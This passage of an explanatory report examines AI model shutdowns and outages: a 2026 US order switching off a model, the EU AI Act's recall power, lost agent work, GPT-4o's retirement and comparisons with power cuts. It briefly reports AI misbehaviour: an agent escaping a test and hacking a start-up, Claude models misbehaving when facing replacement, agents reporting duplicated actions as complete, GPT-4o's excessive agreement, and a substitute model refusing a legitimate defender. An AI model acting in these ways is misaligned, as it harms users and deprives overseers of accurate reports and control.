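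Congress considered giving the government an explicit power to stop a model. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Such a law could address Rozenshtein's main complaint, that the government had switched off a model without standards or a defined process, but only if the law included both. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided the law makes the process transparent and fair.

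The administration chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the most advanced models. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

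On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures could make a dangerous release less likely, but they don't settle who can become a trusted partner or what the government must do before it orders another shutdown.

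### Europe's written power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

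The two systems differ most in what the authorities owe the developer:

| | US directive of June 2026 | Article 93 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, with doubts about whether it covers remote use | A power written for general-purpose AI models |
| Reasons | A general fear of diversion, without technical details | The Commission has to state its exact grounds |
| Notice | Immediate effect | Normally at least 10 working days for the developer to respond |
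| Way to contest it | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Respond first, then go to the EU courts |

Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

Ten working days from the evening of 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos partly return. Under the European timetable, Anthropic could have spent those two weeks improving its classifier while its customers kept access to the model, and then offered the classifier as a binding commitment. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the delay would have given attackers two weeks to use it. In urgent cases, the Act lets the Commission act first and hear the developer afterwards.

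That exception could bring the European process close to the American one, since officials who fear a cyberattack will usually think the matter urgent. The standard for the harshest measures, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, is also loose. The article itself requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. By contrast, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, based on an evaluation of the model, before it can demand steps to reduce that risk. Courts would have to decide how much evidence the Commission needs to justify the harshest measures.

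Both systems also leave the model's users dependent on the developer to argue their case. The AI Act gives the developer a right to respond, but gives no equivalent right to a hospital or software company that relies on the model. Fable's users depended on Anthropic in much the same way in June.

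## What is lost when a model session stops midway?

Some of Fable 5's users were in the middle of work when Anthropic switched the model off on 12 June 2026. Simon Willison was timing the shutdown with a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. He logged a reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error message a minute later, more than four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived. He lost nothing because each greeting was a complete task, but an agent cut off halfway through reorganising a company's accounts could have left them in disarray.

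### Where the unfinished work is

Part of the work is stored on the provider's computers, including the conversation so far, a cache of intermediate results and, with some models, reasoning that the customer never sees. The server can rebuild the cache, but hidden reasoning is harder to replace. In *AgentBaton* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues handed unfinished tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol to another model. OpenAI doesn't reveal Sol's full reasoning, so the researchers could pass on what Sol had done but not all the reasoning behind it.

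After a cutoff, the user still has files, and perhaps logs or a copy of the chat, but these may not show why the agent made a change. Any emails the agent sent, payments it made or changes it made in other companies' systems also remain, and restoring the conversation doesn't reverse them.

A brief interruption therefore needs a different remedy from a loss of working state. If only the connection breaks, the agent needs a way to reconnect to the same task. If the working state is lost, the agent needs a copy saved elsewhere. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested both remedies. In all 72 matched comparisons, agents with a way to reconnect recovered from a brief interruption and agents without one did not. Keeping a copy outside the agent's own process made an equally large difference when the working state was lost.

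### An agent stops after copying 60% of the records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent plans to copy every record, check the copies and then delete the originals. Its session ends after it has copied 6,000 records.

At this point the company has lost no data, because the old database still holds all 10,000 records. But if the person or model that continues the job starts again from the first record, the new database ends up with 16,000 entries, 6,000 of them duplicates. If the successor instead assumes the copying is complete and deletes the old database, the company loses 4,000 customer records.

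Software engineers have several standard protections against this. One is the transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If the whole job is one transaction, the database discards the 6,000 copies when the session ends, and the next attempt starts cleanly but has to repeat all the work. Smaller transactions lose less work. With 800 records in each, the database keeps seven complete batches, or 5,600 records, and discards only the 400 from the eighth.

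Another protection is to make each step repeatable, so that running it twice has the same result as running it once. If the agent files each record under its customer number and replaces any copy already there, starting again produces 10,000 records and no duplicates. But if customers are already using the new database, rerunning a step could overwrite a customer's new address with the old one.

The next agent can use a log of finished batches to find where to start. But if the previous agent copied a batch and stopped before logging it, the next agent copies those 800 records again. If the previous agent logged the batch first and stopped before copying it, the next agent skips those 800 records. The usual solution is to put the log entry in the same transaction as the batch, so that the database keeps both or neither.

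| Protection | New database after the stop | What happens if the next agent continues correctly | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 records | It has to compare the databases to find the missing 4,000 | Duplicates, or deleting the originals too early |
| One large transaction | Empty | It repeats all 6,000 copies | Frequent interruptions could stop the job from ever finishing |
| Repeatable steps | 6,000 records | It can safely start again from the first record | Overwriting newer information |
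| Batches of 800 with a log | 5,600 records | It repeats 400 copies | Actions outside the database |

None of these protections covers emails. If the agent also emailed each customer as it copied their record, nobody can recall the last 400 emails, even though the database can discard the matching copies.

### When checking can't reveal what happened

An interruption can also make it unclear whether the agent's last action worked. Suppose the agent sends a billing service a request to charge a customer, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may have been lost, it may still be in transit, or the service may have charged the customer and only the reply was lost.

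The agent can look for the charge in the customer's account and stop if it finds one. If it finds none, the request is either lost or late, and the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job has to resend a lost request, so it will also resend a late one, and the customer will pay twice. Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take to arrive.

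Li also tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated tasks. The leading models repeated an action in 0.5% of cases when an immediate check could show whether the first request had gone through, and in 56% when that request was still on its way. Agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as complete in 90% of cases, so a user who relied on the agent's report would usually miss the mistake.

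The standard remedy is to give each action a reference number, which the service uses to ignore repeats. When every service accepted these numbers, the share of tasks with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But the number must still be available after the interruption, because if the replacement creates a new one for the same payment, the service won't recognize the repeat.

### Why a replacement misreads half-finished work

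Suppose the company had told the first agent to leave out 50 customers who had asked for their data to be erased. If that instruction was only in the conversation, a replacement that has access only to the two databases will find 50 records missing and copy them. Even an agent that still has its conversation can make this kind of mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that web agents often continued with outdated assumptions after a user changed the instructions midway.

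In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much the missing history matters. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and gave the unfinished files to three successor models. Some successors also received a full record of what the first agent had done, or notes about it. The full record cut the median number of steps the successors needed by 57% to 59%.

In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct and the successor only had to leave it that way. Successors broke it in 5% to 23% of these cases, depending on the model, when they had just the files, and in 3% to 7% when they had the full record. The models were fairly small, so the best current models may do better, but they would still have to guess at any reasons the files don't contain.

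*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice and hands over to another model before sending the receipt. The successor might pay again, switch to a different invoice, or report success without sending anything. Across five sets of tool-use tasks, successors that simply took over completed 58.9% of the tasks. A separate record of what was finished and what still had to be done raised this to 62.1%. When the system also made successors plan all the remaining work, and checked the plan before letting them act, the figure rose to 70.8%.

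Giving a successor more of the interrupted session's history doesn't always help. In *ContinuityBench*, which used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruption reduced average task success from 41.7% to 28.0%. In 11 of 18 settings, successors did better with a summary alone than with a summary and the full history. Letta (2025), a company that builds agents, started models from other agents' failed attempts and got the worst results when it included the full list of actions. A history of mistakes can mislead a successor, which may explain why the full record helped in KC and Budathoki's tests but not in Letta's.

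Most of these studies measure whether the successor finished the task. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured harm instead. They replayed recorded runs in which an agent's own code had failed after changing something in a simulated app, usually a shop. The same agent then tried to continue. Of the 143 cases they could judge, 30 ended in harm, an estimated rate of 24.6% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Two-thirds of the harmful cases involved a duplicate, such as a second order. In the others, the agent deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

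The plausible range is wide, about 16% to 34%, and most of the runs came from older or smaller models. The result still shows why preventing duplicates isn't enough, since a log of past actions can help stop an agent from repeating an order but can't stop it from placing a new order that is wrong.

### When a weaker substitute does more harm than a stop

A weaker model that takes over may finish the job or ruin it. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through programming tasks in an experiment with 58,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

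| Stronger and weaker model | Weaker model alone | Switch to weaker, without history | Switch to weaker, with history | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

The weaker models built successfully on the stronger models' work, especially when they could read how those models had done it. A substitute that continues a stronger model's work can therefore do much better than you would expect from its own scores.

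How much is lost also depends on when the session stops. On a set of long programming tasks, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.1% by itself. When a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, took over 60% of the way through, the pair solved 67.3%, but when it took over at 30%, they solved only 56.6%. One task in another test required analysing measurements whose horizontal scale needed converting. Qwen failed when it took over before Sol had worked out the conversion, and succeeded when it took over afterwards. A weaker model can often complete a plan that it couldn't have made, but an outage can happen before the plan is ready.

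Switching back to the stronger model can also cause problems. Opus solved 69.2% of tasks when it continued Haiku's unfinished work with the full history, but 79.2% when it restarted from the original files. Restarting was cheaper too, at $0.90 per task compared with $1.61, even including the cost of Haiku's discarded work. Sol also solved more tasks by restarting than by continuing Luna's work, although restarting cost more. After an outage, a user may therefore do better to give the restored model the original task than to have it continue the fallback model's work. This works for code, which a user can reset, but not for emails that the fallback has already sent.

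In these experiments a failed task did no harm beyond the wasted effort. Real agents can do lasting damage, so a user has to compare the cost of waiting with the risk that a substitute model makes a harmful mistake. Suppose waiting a day for the original model would cost the company with the customer records $500. A weaker model could finish the job now, but has a 5% chance of deleting the old database too early, which would cost $50,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, so waiting is better. If the company first removes the agent's permission to delete anything, so that the worst mistake costs $2,000 to repair, the expected loss falls to $100 and the substitute is worth using.

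Switching to a weaker model mid-session is fairly safe when its mistakes are easy to see and reverse. Drafting a report is a good example, provided the user knows which model wrote it. The case for stopping the session instead is strongest when the agent can spend money, delete data or contact people.

In ordinary conversation, switching models can even help. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model conduct most of a conversation and another give the last reply. On an instruction-following test, success rates ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when the second model handled the whole conversation. Weaker models often gained from a stronger model's earlier replies. On questions about a passage of text, some models seemed to stick to a predecessor's wrong answers even though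 the passage was still available to them.

### What the shutdown and ordinary outages did to work in progress

Anthropic told developers that existing Fable sessions would end with an error and that new sessions would open with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). This was sensible for agents with unfinished work, because it let their users look at that work before another model continued it.

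Not everyone's experience matched the notice. In *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, a blogger who runs software systems describes losing Fable during a live session. He learned of it from a banner announcing a fallback model, before he saw the news. He first asked what had broken and how much of his work relied on Fable being available. Such accounts show that the shutdown interrupted work, but not how often it left databases half-changed or payments repeated.

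Ordinary technical faults have interrupted far more people. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network, disrupting ChatGPT and the OpenAI API for more than ten hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, kept many people out of both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours. A user who had planned to switch from one to the other could have found both unavailable.

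Companies usually report how long an outage lasted and how many requests failed. Neither figure measures how much work was lost. A thousand failed requests might come from a thousand people who asked again an hour later, or from a few agents that kept retrying the same payment.

### People who lost GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

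OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the second withdrawal, on 13 February 2026. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). For every 100 million users, that is 100,000 people.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said GPT-4o would remain available through the API. But on 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. Wu notes that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so people who moved to the API to keep the GPT-4o they knew got an older one.

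*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. Two researchers read and classified all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called the model a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a heavy blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so these percentages describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

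Wu collected 61,846 posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of a relationship or way of working they had built with it, and because they found its replacements inadequate. This sample is much larger but has the same bias, since Wu searched for a hashtag used to demand the model's return. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that reactions differed greatly between Japanese and English speakers, with some groups expressing loss much sooner than others.

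Many users called the newer models cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. But an equally empathetic replacement could still feel like a stranger to someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year.

Users of companion chatbots had already gone through something similar. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbots, and a study that Lai summarises found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion. Jaime Banks found that users of another companion app, Soulmate, also spoke of death or departure when it shut down. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users and a 12-week study of 25, which found that such relationships usually develop gradually, so a new chatbot may not be able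 to replace the old one quickly, even if it has the same abilities.

This research shows that some people did grieve, but not how common the grief was or how long it lasted. Most of the studies relied on small groups of volunteers or on public posts, and did not measure people's mental health before and after the loss.

Keeping a model available can also do harm. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's excessive agreement with users contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD's AI-generated summary says the lawsuits prompted the model's retirement, whereas OpenAI cited low usage. If the allegations are true, the attachment that made losing GPT-4o painful may also have made continued access dangerous for some users.

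### A conversation cut off during a crisis

Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they are thinking of suicide, and their next message produces an error or a notice that they have reached their usage limit. Even if the provider still has the whole conversation, the person gets no reply when they most need one, and may not try again. If they turn to another service, they have to explain everything again.

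Switching to another model keeps the conversation going but may suddenly change its tone. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model midway, whichever model the user had chosen. The new model might give safer advice, but the user might also feel that the one they were confiding in had left and handed them to someone else.

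There is very little evidence on which of these is worse. Studies based on public posts would miss someone who stopped talking to anybody. The experiments on switching models scored code, answers to reading questions and how well formatting instructions were followed, which are weak evidence of how a frightened person would react. It would be unethical for researchers to cut people off at random, but they could compare what users did after accidental outages if providers shared the data in a way that protected privacy.

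### Could it matter to the model?

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. Some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study it later, and in tests some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement. The company also thought that models might have interests, though it was very uncertain.

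If models have no experiences, ending their use matters only to people. If they do, it is unclear what a shutdown would harm. Ending a session doesn't change the weights, which may be running thousands of other conversations. The conversation does end, but it would have ended anyway when the user finished.

Keeping the weights is an inexpensive precaution, because someone could run a retired model again if it turned out to matter. The interviews are harder to interpret because a model learns to talk about endings from human writing, and its developer's training also shapes how it describes itself. An answer that sounds calm or distressed is therefore weak evidence of what, if anything, the model feels.

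## How does losing a model differ from losing a physical supply?

Electricity regulators use the value of lost load, an estimate of what a unit of undelivered electricity costs customers, to decide how much to spend on preventing power cuts. The same idea could in principle apply to an AI model, but a session with a model differs from a supply of electricity in ways that make its loss harder to price.

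### How economists put a price on a power cut

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which a consultancy prepared for the Texas grid operator, describes four methods:

- Surveys ask customers about imaginary power cuts.
- Market behaviour shows what customers already pay to protect themselves, for example by buying a generator.
- Production losses come from dividing economic output by the electricity used to make it. If a factory makes $1,000 of goods an hour with 100 kilowatt-hours, each missing kilowatt-hour costs about $10.
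- Questionnaires after a real power cut ask customers what it cost them.

Each method has a weakness. People may not act as they say they would in a survey. Spending on generators can understate the loss, because a family that can't afford one may still suffer badly without power. The production method can overstate the loss if the factory catches up later, or understate it if the power cut also ruins materials.

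Brattle surveyed households and businesses. It asked households whether they would pay a one-off fee for a hypothetical backup service that would spare them a particular power cut. It then offered a lower fee to those who had refused a high one, and a higher fee to those who had accepted a low one. Businesses estimated their own costs, including lost sales and spoiled goods. Only about 3% of the households and 1% of the businesses that received the survey completed it, so Brattle weighted the answers to match the Texan population.

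These are the results for a one-hour cut on a weekday afternoon without warning:

| Customer | Average use in an hour | Loss per power cut | Loss per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1.8 kilowatt-hours | $7 | $4 |
| Small business | 1.9 kilowatt-hours | $1,268 | $667 |
| Medium or large business | 326 kilowatt-hours | $7,413 | $23 |

The small business has by far the highest loss per kilowatt-hour because it uses about as much electricity as a home but has sales and wages at stake. The usage-weighted average for the whole region was about $36 per kilowatt-hour. The Texas regulator adopted the estimates for its work on market design, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

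Australia's energy regulator found a different pattern in a survey of nearly 6,000 customers. *Values of Customer Reliability 2024* (AER, 2024) gives A$41 per kilowatt-hour for homes in the main eastern market, A$34 for commercial businesses and only A$5 for very large metal producers. The value for Australian homes was therefore higher than for most businesses and, after converting the currency, several times the value for Texan homes.

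Estimates for the largest customers are especially uncertain. The Australian estimate for very large industrial sites fell from A$142 in 2019 (in 2024 prices) to A$12 in 2024. The regulator had only 40 usable responses from very large businesses in the first survey and 37 in the second, and about a fifth of the second group had also taken part in the first.

### Why the price changes with time and warning

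A Texan household would pay $7 to avoid one hour without power, $12 to avoid two and $20 to avoid eight, so each extra hour adds less. Larger businesses' losses, by contrast, nearly triple when an outage doubles in length, from about $17,000 at eight hours to $49,000 at 16.

Long power cuts also cause new kinds of harm. *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), from the British network company Electricity North West, starts with the value of lost load and adds costs that the standard figure omits. Brattle likewise advises against using its estimates for one-day and three-day cuts to plan for disasters.

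Advance warning cut the cost of a one-hour interruption from $1,268 to $703 for small Texas businesses and from $7,413 to $5,347 for larger ones. But over 40% of respondents in every group said they would need at least eight hours' notice for it to help much, and 20% to 35% said no amount of notice would.

The season made no clear difference in Texas. In Britain, *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, by the economics consultancy NERA, found that customers cared more about avoiding power cuts in winter. Yet the loss per unit of electricity was lower in winter, because the same calculation divides customers' loss by the electricity they use, and they use more then. NERA suggests it may be time to stop quoting the figure per unit.

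### The deaths that an average leaves out

On 14 August 2003, a power failure hit the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. New York City lost electricity at about 4:10 pm, when temperatures were above 90°F, and didn't regain full power until the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the failure also stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that supply water to buildings with more than six floors.

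Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, used death records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died in the city anyway, allowing for the weather and the time of year. They found that accidental deaths rose 122% and other deaths rose 25%, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, so the extra deaths weren't just frail people dying a few days early.

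Many more people fell ill. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues linked a rise in emergency calls and hospital visits for breathing and heart problems to failed breathing devices. Today, 7.6% of New York City households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17%.

As a rough estimate, if each of the 90 deaths counts as a loss of $10 million, the total is $900 million, or about $110 for each of the city's eight million residents. In a survey, the average Texan household was willing to pay $31 to avoid a whole day without power, and most households have more than one member. Most people answering such a survey are thinking about inconvenience, because the danger falls mainly on a few of them.

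Even among households with medical needs, willingness to pay may not reflect the danger of a power cut. In Brattle's survey, these households would pay more than others to avoid short power cuts, but not longer ones. Yet longer cuts carry more medical risk, since many batteries in home medical equipment last only about eight hours. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) reports that battery life and covers 23 million Americans aged 65 or over. It found that emergency admissions rose by 2% for heart and circulatory disease and 3% for respiratory disease around power cuts of eight hours or more. The effect on people who lost power could be larger, because the study counted a whole county as affected when as few as 1% of its customers lost power.

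The death toll of another power cut could be quite different from New York's. Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025, in mild weather, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths from Spain's official monitoring system but couldn't rule out chance, since similar rises had occurred in other years.

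### A kilowatt-hour is interchangeable and a session isn't

A kettle works equally well on electricity from a wind farm or a gas plant, but two AI models can give different answers to the same question. Even the same model may be of little use without the user's earlier conversation with it. Most other differences between the two kinds of supply follow from this.

| | Electricity, water or gas | Hosted model |
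|---|---|---|
| Threat to life | Direct: heat, cold, failed medical devices, unsafe water | Mostly indirect, through work or advice that depends on it |
| How fast harm grows | Seconds for some medical devices, hours for a freezer | Seconds in a crisis, days or weeks for much office work |
| Storage and backup | Batteries, generators, tanks | Earlier answers and finished software, but nothing for new questions |
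| Substitutes | Hard to connect quickly, but as good as the original | Often available within minutes, but may be weaker or refuse the task |
| Accumulated work | Spoiled food or a ruined batch in a factory | An unfinished session, partly stored by the provider |
| Noticing a reduction | Lights go out, water pressure drops | A weaker model may sound just as confident |
| How many lose it at once | Usually one region | Possibly every user in the world |
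| After restoration | The same supply | Perhaps a different version, or no session |

Some of a model's value survives an outage. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied developers of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of developers releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later and rebounded the day after that. Programs already running kept trading as usual, because they don't need to query a model before each trade.

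The result suggests that a short outage mainly delays this kind of work. The evidence is indirect, because the blockchain doesn't show who uses AI. Releases of software unrelated to trading didn't fall. That is surprising if developers depend on AI for all their code, although much of that software may be routine.

People who lose access to a model can also keep what they learned from it, whereas practice with electric light doesn't help anyone read in the dark. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it went down.

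A reduction in quality is much harder to detect in a model than in a physical supply, which is why Fable's hidden safeguard caused such concern. A user can check a socket's voltage with an inexpensive meter but has no equivalent way to check whether an answer came from a model working at full capability.

Losing a model can also affect a wider area than a blackout. The Iberian power failure affected more than 50 million people in neighbouring countries, while the shutdown of Fable in June 2026 affected users on every continent within hours. But most of Fable's users could switch to another model straight away, whereas a household in Madrid couldn't connect itself to another country's grid.

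### One hour without electricity or a model

To compare the two losses directly, suppose that a home, a hospital, a software team and a security team each lose electricity for an hour and, on another day, lose their AI model for an hour. The home's $7 for electricity comes from the Texas survey. The other figures rest on invented assumptions:

- The home would pay $1 to keep its chatbot for the hour.
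- An hour with no power at all has a 10% chance of killing one hospital patient, counted as a loss of $10 million. The hospital uses its model only to write up notes, so losing it costs 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour.
- The software team has ten people who each cost $100 an hour. They can't work without power, and produce a third less without the model.
- The security team is trying to stop an intruder in a distant data centre that still has power. Each hour in which the team can't work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a breach costing $5 million. Without the model the team works at half speed, which adds 5 points.
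- Backup power works 99 times out of 100. A substitute model makes up 80% of the loss.

The expected losses are:

| | Electricity, no backup | Electricity, with backup | Model, no substitute | Model, with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $7 | $0.07 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Hospital | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Software team | $1,000 | $10 | $333 | $67 |
| Security team | $500,000 | $5,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

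All four lose more from the power cut if they have no backup, but with backup, everyone except the hospital loses more from the missing model. A generator that starts provides electricity as good as the grid's, while the substitute model in this example is always somewhat worse than the original.

The estimates depend most on the assumed chance that a lost hour causes serious, irreversible harm. Doubling everyone's wages would raise the software team's loss without the model to $667 but leave the security team's at $250,000. If the slower response raised the chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5, the security team's loss would fall to $5,000.

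The hospital's result is just as sensitive. Suppose its model also warns nurses when a patient is getting worse, and losing it for an hour raises the chance of a death by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss rises by $10,000, five times the cost of writing notes by hand. The loss therefore depends more on what the hospital uses the model for than on how many staff use it.

The quality of the substitute matters most to the security team. If the other model's safeguards misclassify the defender as an attacker and it refuses to examine the attacker's code, it makes up none of the loss. Time to catch up may matter more to the software team. If that team recovers half of the missing work later in the week, its loss without a substitute falls to about $167.

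Average figures for real customers can hide these risks. Brattle estimated a loss of $3,680 per power cut for a group that includes hospitals, police stations, fire stations and waterworks. Many of them probably answered with their generators in mind, so the figure is a poor guide to what a hospital would lose if its generator failed.

### Nobody seems to have measured a value of lost load for AI

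There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of what different customers lose per hour or per request when an AI model is unavailable. A few researchers have developed related measures.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) comes closest. It treats the cost of a request as the sum of four parts:

cost = processing cost + cost of waiting + cost of an error + cost of getting no answer

The last part, the "price of abstention", is what a user would pay to get an answer rather than none. If a lawyer would pay $5 for an answer and makes 20 requests an hour, an hour's outage would cost $100 on this measure. That sum assumes the requests are independent. If they all belong to one contract due that afternoon, missing the deadline could cost far more than $100. If the lawyer can ask the same questions later, the loss could be close to zero.

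The supplier's loss is easier to calculate, but it doesn't measure what the customer loses. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values the computing lost while a data centre waits for electricity by multiplying the idle chip-hours by the market rent for a chip. The same method applied to a blackout would count only the electricity that the utility failed to sell. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity a Texan home misses in an hour would sell for 27 cents, but the household would pay $7 to have it.

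*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what customers would lose if AI companies moved computing power to safety research and released better models later. Under one policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of the value over the first two years. These percentages are based on an assumed formula for the value of better models, not on measured losses.

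Researchers could adapt the methods used for electricity by asking companies what an hour without their model would cost them, or by looking at what those companies already pay for a second provider. But a single figure per token would probably be even more misleading than one per kilowatt-hour, since a short answer during a cyberattack may matter more than a thousand long ones about holiday plans.

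### Is AI becoming a utility?

In everyday speech, a utility is a service people rely on so heavily that they build their lives around it. Economists and regulators usually also mean that it provides a standard product, has few competitors and must serve everyone on fair terms. AI increasingly fits the everyday meaning, at least for some people, but it fits the stricter one poorly.

The best argument for calling AI a utility is how people react when they lose it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long work would take. They compared the experience to living without a car, a dishwasher or a convenience store. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had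 a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Oh and colleagues conclude that language models have become a kind of infrastructure for office work. Participants depended on AI partly because they felt that everyone else used it and that they would fall behind without it. One said his professor had told him to use it for paperwork. Even though the researchers had chosen people who already depended on AI, participants mostly kept working without it. Some found colleagues more helpful than a chatbot, and several understood their work better or felt that it was more their own.

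A much larger test came in 2023, when Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers there with others in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban but found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Bonabi and colleagues point out that this study compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began, while theirs covered four months. Both results could be right if people manage well for a few days by finishing work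 already under way, then slow down as new problems arise.

Both studies found effects far smaller than that of a power cut on a factory. But ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and suggested code, while today's agents carry out whole tasks. If a company used agents for its accounting and no longer employed anyone who could do the work, losing access to them would probably reduce its output by much more than 6.4%. Dependence on AI therefore varies widely between users, and probably grows as they lose the skills or staff to do without it.

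One argument against calling AI a utility is that people can choose between many AI companies, while most have only one electricity network and one water pipe. That choice is less useful to someone who needs a particular model or can't move their work out of a session, and a shared fault can take down several services at once.

AI services are also less dependable than a utility in a rich country. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026. They totaled about 2,590 hours, or roughly 85 hours a year for each company. The average American electricity customer spent eight hours without power in 2020, a record at the time, according to McBrien and colleagues. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many AI disruptions affect only some users or features.

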